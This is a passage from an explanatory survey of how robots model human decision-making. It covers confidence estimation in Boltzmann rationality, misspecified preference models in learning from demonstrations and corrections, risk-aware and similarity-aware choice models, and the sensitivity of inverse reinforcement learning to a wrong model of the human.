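| Walked straight to a known goal | Similar for all three robots | Similar for all three robots |
| Walked around a spill the robot didn't know about | Largest with estimated β | Shortest with estimated β |
| Visited two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three robots | Several seconds shorter with estimated β |

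Estimating β therefore did no harm when the model was right and helped when it was wrong. The comparison slightly favours estimating β, since the two fixed values were extremes and a moderate one might have done almost as well. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the quadcopter.

The robot with the lowest confidence came closer to people near the spill than the robot that estimated β, possibly because the model predicts a random walk when β is near zero, and a random walk doesn't go far. After 16 random steps to the left or right, a person is typically about 4 steps from where they started, while someone walking straight to an unlisted goal is 16 steps away. Low confidence widens the prediction around the person's current position, but it still gives very little probability to the journey they are making.

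The 1 percent limit also applies to each moment separately, which Fisac and colleagues acknowledge underestimates the risk of the whole flight. They rely on the robot replanning continually as its predictions change. More recently, *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for this kind of prediction.

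Doubt about the model should also make a robot less inclined to probe. In the earlier lane-change example, one nudge had an expected gain of 0.21 nats of information about whether a driver was attentive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that neither of the robot's driver models applies, and that the driver then brakes half the time whether attentive or not. The expected gain falls to 0.05 nats. A robot that treats hand-built models as certain, such as the 2016 model of a distracted driver, will overestimate what it can learn from a reaction.

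### Corrections the robot can't explain

A wrong model does more harm when a robot learns from people's instructions, because the robot changes its own aims in response. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to a robot arm carrying a cup. The arm can represent a person's preferences only as weights on the features in its model, such as the distance from the cup to the table. If someone pushes the arm for any other reason, an ordinary learning method will still interpret the push as information about those features.

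The researchers estimate β jointly with the weights. They fix the overall size of the weights, since β means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed. When β is close to zero for every set of weights, the robot can ask what the person meant, or ignore the input and keep its previous estimate.

Twelve people guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table under different instructions. The robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

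- *Keep away from the laptop.* Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with high confidence.
- *Keep away from your body.* The robot had no such feature, and its confidence was low for every set of weights.
- *Keep away from your body, with the person starting in another position.* Some of the paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the laptop was the reason.
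- *Keep close to the table.* The robot knew this feature, but the path that scored best dropped to the table at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration looked noisy, although all 12 together gave the right answer.

The third case is the worrying one because the robot could not have detected the problem from those paths. It would need demonstrations in which avoiding the body and avoiding the laptop required different movements.

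Joint estimation is too slow while someone is pushing the arm, so for corrections the researchers used a shortcut. The robot works out the smallest push, u*, that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. It then estimates β as:

β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²)

Here ‖u_H‖ is the strength of the actual push. If someone pushes with strength 5 when 4.8 would have been enough, the denominator is about 2. If 3 would have been enough, the denominator is 16 and β̂ is about one-eighth as large. In the second case, much of the effort went into something the robot doesn't measure. The robot then changes its weights only to the extent that the push seems to concern a feature it knows.

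Another 12 people tested this in four tasks, with one robot that used a fixed β and one that estimated it. In two tasks, the robot had no feature for what people were correcting, and estimating β left its behaviour significantly closer to what they had been told to teach it (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference in the other two tasks. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find that the robot understood the task better or completed it more successfully. This makes sense, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

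Bobu and colleagues identify two deeper limits. If the list of preferences is long enough, any single input will probably fit one of them, so the robot needs many varied inputs before it can tell that the list is incomplete. The robot also can't tell from a low β whether the list lacks the right preference or the person has a listed preference but chooses in a way that noisy rationality doesn't describe.

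### Choices that involve risk

Noisy rationality has some known failures of the second sort. For any β of zero or more, it predicts that people will choose the best option at least as often as any other, so with two options it can't predict that most people will take the worse one.

People do this quite reliably when risk is involved. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the example of a choice between a certain $100 and an 80 percent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100. The researchers replaced the usual expected reward with one from Cumulative Prospect Theory, a model from behavioural economics that distorts both rewards and probabilities. For gains, the distortions are:

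v(R) = R^a

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

With a = 0.88 and c = 0.61, for example, the perceived value of $100 is 57.5 and that of $130 is 72.5. An 80 percent chance counts as 61 percent, so the gamble is worth 0.61 × 72.5, or about 44, and the certain $100 is clearly better. The model has separate settings for losses, which can weigh more heavily than gains. It then applies the exponential formula to the distorted values, so the model still predicts random errors.

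The researchers asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light in a rental car. They could accelerate and risk a $500 ticket, or stop and pay a fine for returning the car late. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5 percent chance of turning red and accelerating had the higher expected reward. The risk-aware model predicted their choices better than noisy rationality did. In a second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups together. People finished more efficiently with a robot that used the risk-aware model, and they preferred working with it.

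Another possible explanation for the yellow-light result is that some people stop because they think running a red light is wrong or dangerous. The researchers' calculation included only the fines. If so, the reward function was incomplete, and the model of risk may have fitted the answers partly by making up for what was missing. Either explanation will do for a robot that only has to predict whether the car will stop, but a robot that has to work out what the driver cares about needs the correct one.

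### Many similar options

Noisy rationality can also give too much weight to near-duplicates, as the scoring of whole driving routes did. If two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on each side, each has a probability of 50 percent. But if the designer lists three almost identical paths on the right instead of one, the probability of going left drops to 25 percent.

This affects inference as well as prediction. Suppose there is one path on each side, and the robot considers it equally likely that the person has no preference or prefers the left enough to choose it 90 percent of the time. If the person goes left, the probability of a preference should rise to 0.64. If the right side instead has three nearly identical paths, the same choice raises it to 0.75, because the robot's model now gives a person with no preference a lower chance of going left.

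Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed an action model that accounts for similarity between options, so that adding options on one side doesn't drastically reduce the probability of the other. They tested it on learning from people's demonstrations with a robot arm. This correction matters most for robot arms and cars because their possible movements are continuous, so any list of them is a sample chosen by the designer and may not cover both sides equally.

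### Mistakes that persist

Noisy rationality also treats each mistake as independent of the last, but people tend to repeat the same choice in the same situation. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A robot that assumes noisy rationality and already knows the person's goal and rewards can't learn from this, so it still predicts route B on the fifth day.

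The remedy is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its expected total reward. In this model, a person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one, but does not switch policies, so each action is evidence about the policy and helps to predict later actions.

Suppose two routes are equally long. Noisy rationality gives each a probability of 0.50 every day, whatever the person did before. With the starting distribution that the researchers used in most of their experiments, which gives more weight to people who rarely vary their route, the predicted probability of route A instead rises to 0.86 after the person takes it for one day and 0.95 after four.

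There are far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network that takes a situation and a set of random numbers. Each set of numbers produces a different policy. Training favours policies that achieve high reward and that differ from one another. It requires the person's reward function but no human data.

The new model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, noisy rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate recorded play and needs much more data from the same kitchens. It adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes.

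This is strong evidence against noisy rationality in a game with many small decisions. The evidence that the new model helps a robot cooperate is less clear. In simulation, robots trained with it worked better with an imitation of a human player than robots trained with noisy rationality. But robots that could remember their partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots that couldn't, so the benefit probably came from training with more varied partners rather than from adapting to their current partner.

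Laidlaw and Dragan also conclude that if an action model can't explain what people do when their reward function is known, it can't be expected to recover the right reward function from their behaviour. They expected the new model to do better at this but left testing this to later work.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a smaller change, which keeps noisy rationality but lets β depend on the situation. The model could then represent someone who is careful on stairs and careless in a corridor, but still not someone who usually picks the worse option.

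Designers can also learn the whole action model from data or take it from a language model, as in the 2026 construction task. This avoids assuming noisy rationality, but the resulting model can also be wrong, and AutoToM's results depended heavily on which language model it used. Such a system also needs a check like the one on β. Ranking the hypotheses doesn't show whether all of them fit badly, so the language model would have to estimate how probable the person's action was under each one, and the designer would have to compare those estimates with chance.

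### How much the errors matter

Some errors in the action model are harmless. If a robot infers a whole reward function from plenty of data and assumes β = 1 when the real value is 2, it infers every reward at twice its true value, but the best policy stays the same.

A robot that is wrong about how far ahead a person looks can badly misjudge what that person values. Suppose someone can reach a reward of 4 in one step or a reward of 10 in three steps, and has a discount factor of 0.5. The nearer reward is worth 2 to them and the farther one 1.25, so they take the nearer one. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the nearer reward is at least 81 percent as large as the farther one, when it is actually 40 percent as large.

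Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study this kind of misspecification in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both misspecification and the ambiguity that remains even when the model is correct.

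*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a nearly correct action model does not, in general, guarantee a nearly correct reward function. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation but whose reward function the robot gets badly wrong.

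In one illustration, a robot sees a person take a single action and tries to infer one unknown number, θ, between 0 and 1. The person behaves as the robot's model predicts unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around the one the robot saw. If the interval is narrow enough, this hardly changes their overall behaviour. The observed action is then overwhelming evidence that θ is below 0.001, but the robot does not infer this because its model is wrong.

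Nobody is likely to meet such a person, because the construction puts the strange behaviour exactly where the robot happened to look. The researchers therefore looked for a condition that rules it out. They require that, as a reward parameter changes, the log-probability of each action curves downwards by at least some amount c, so it can't fall and then rise again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. Under this condition:

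average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the assumed action probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the situations they encounter. If a person who wants cup A really steps left 65 percent of the time and the robot assumes 73 percent, D is about 0.016. With c = 1, the average squared error is then at most about 0.03.

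The result is reassuring, but its condition can fail even in a simple navigation problem, and a designer may not know whether it holds. The bounds can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on D for people who misjudge what their actions will do. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities allows D to be as high as 8. A model with a D of 8 would assign the person's real actions probabilities thousands of times too low.

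Their experimental results were more encouraging than this limit. In small grid worlds and a version of Lunar Lander, they simulated people who overestimated their control, thought too little about the future or were still learning. Small errors in the action model never led to large errors in the inferred reward. They then collected landings from ten real people, who didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained a network to imitate them. As they mixed more of this network into the robot's action model, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate.

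That last test moved the model straight towards the right answer, which real research may not do. A designer could correct one bias and leave another that had been cancelling it out. The robot also had to infer only one number in these tasks, such as the landing pad's position.

Larger errors in the model can leave the robot with a worse estimate than it started with. *Human irrationality*, from 2021, reports that this sometimes happened in simulations where people had systematic biases, such as short-sightedness or optimism, but the robot assumed noisy rationality. The two sets of results are compatible, because a strongly biased person behaves very differently from a noisily rational one.

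A rough idea of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. In many cases, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A model can represent short-sightedness by discounting the future heavily or by ignoring everything beyond a certain number of steps. A robot that assumed one of these when the person followed the other still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

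If the model of the person is correct, biased behaviour can reveal more about their reward function than perfect choices do. In one simulation, a driver had to merge, and a robot had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, so it could gain at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, of information.

| How far ahead the driver planned | Information gained (nats) |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 |
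| 7 steps | 0.004 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the other two cars whatever their preferences, so the robot learned almost nothing about those preferences. Among the more short-sighted drivers, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake and the rest merged, so the robot could learn more about their reward functions even though they drove worse.

The researchers suggest that people could learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they tested only simulated drivers. The robot would need a precise model of this bias to benefit from it. Without one, it might infer that the person likes driving off the road.
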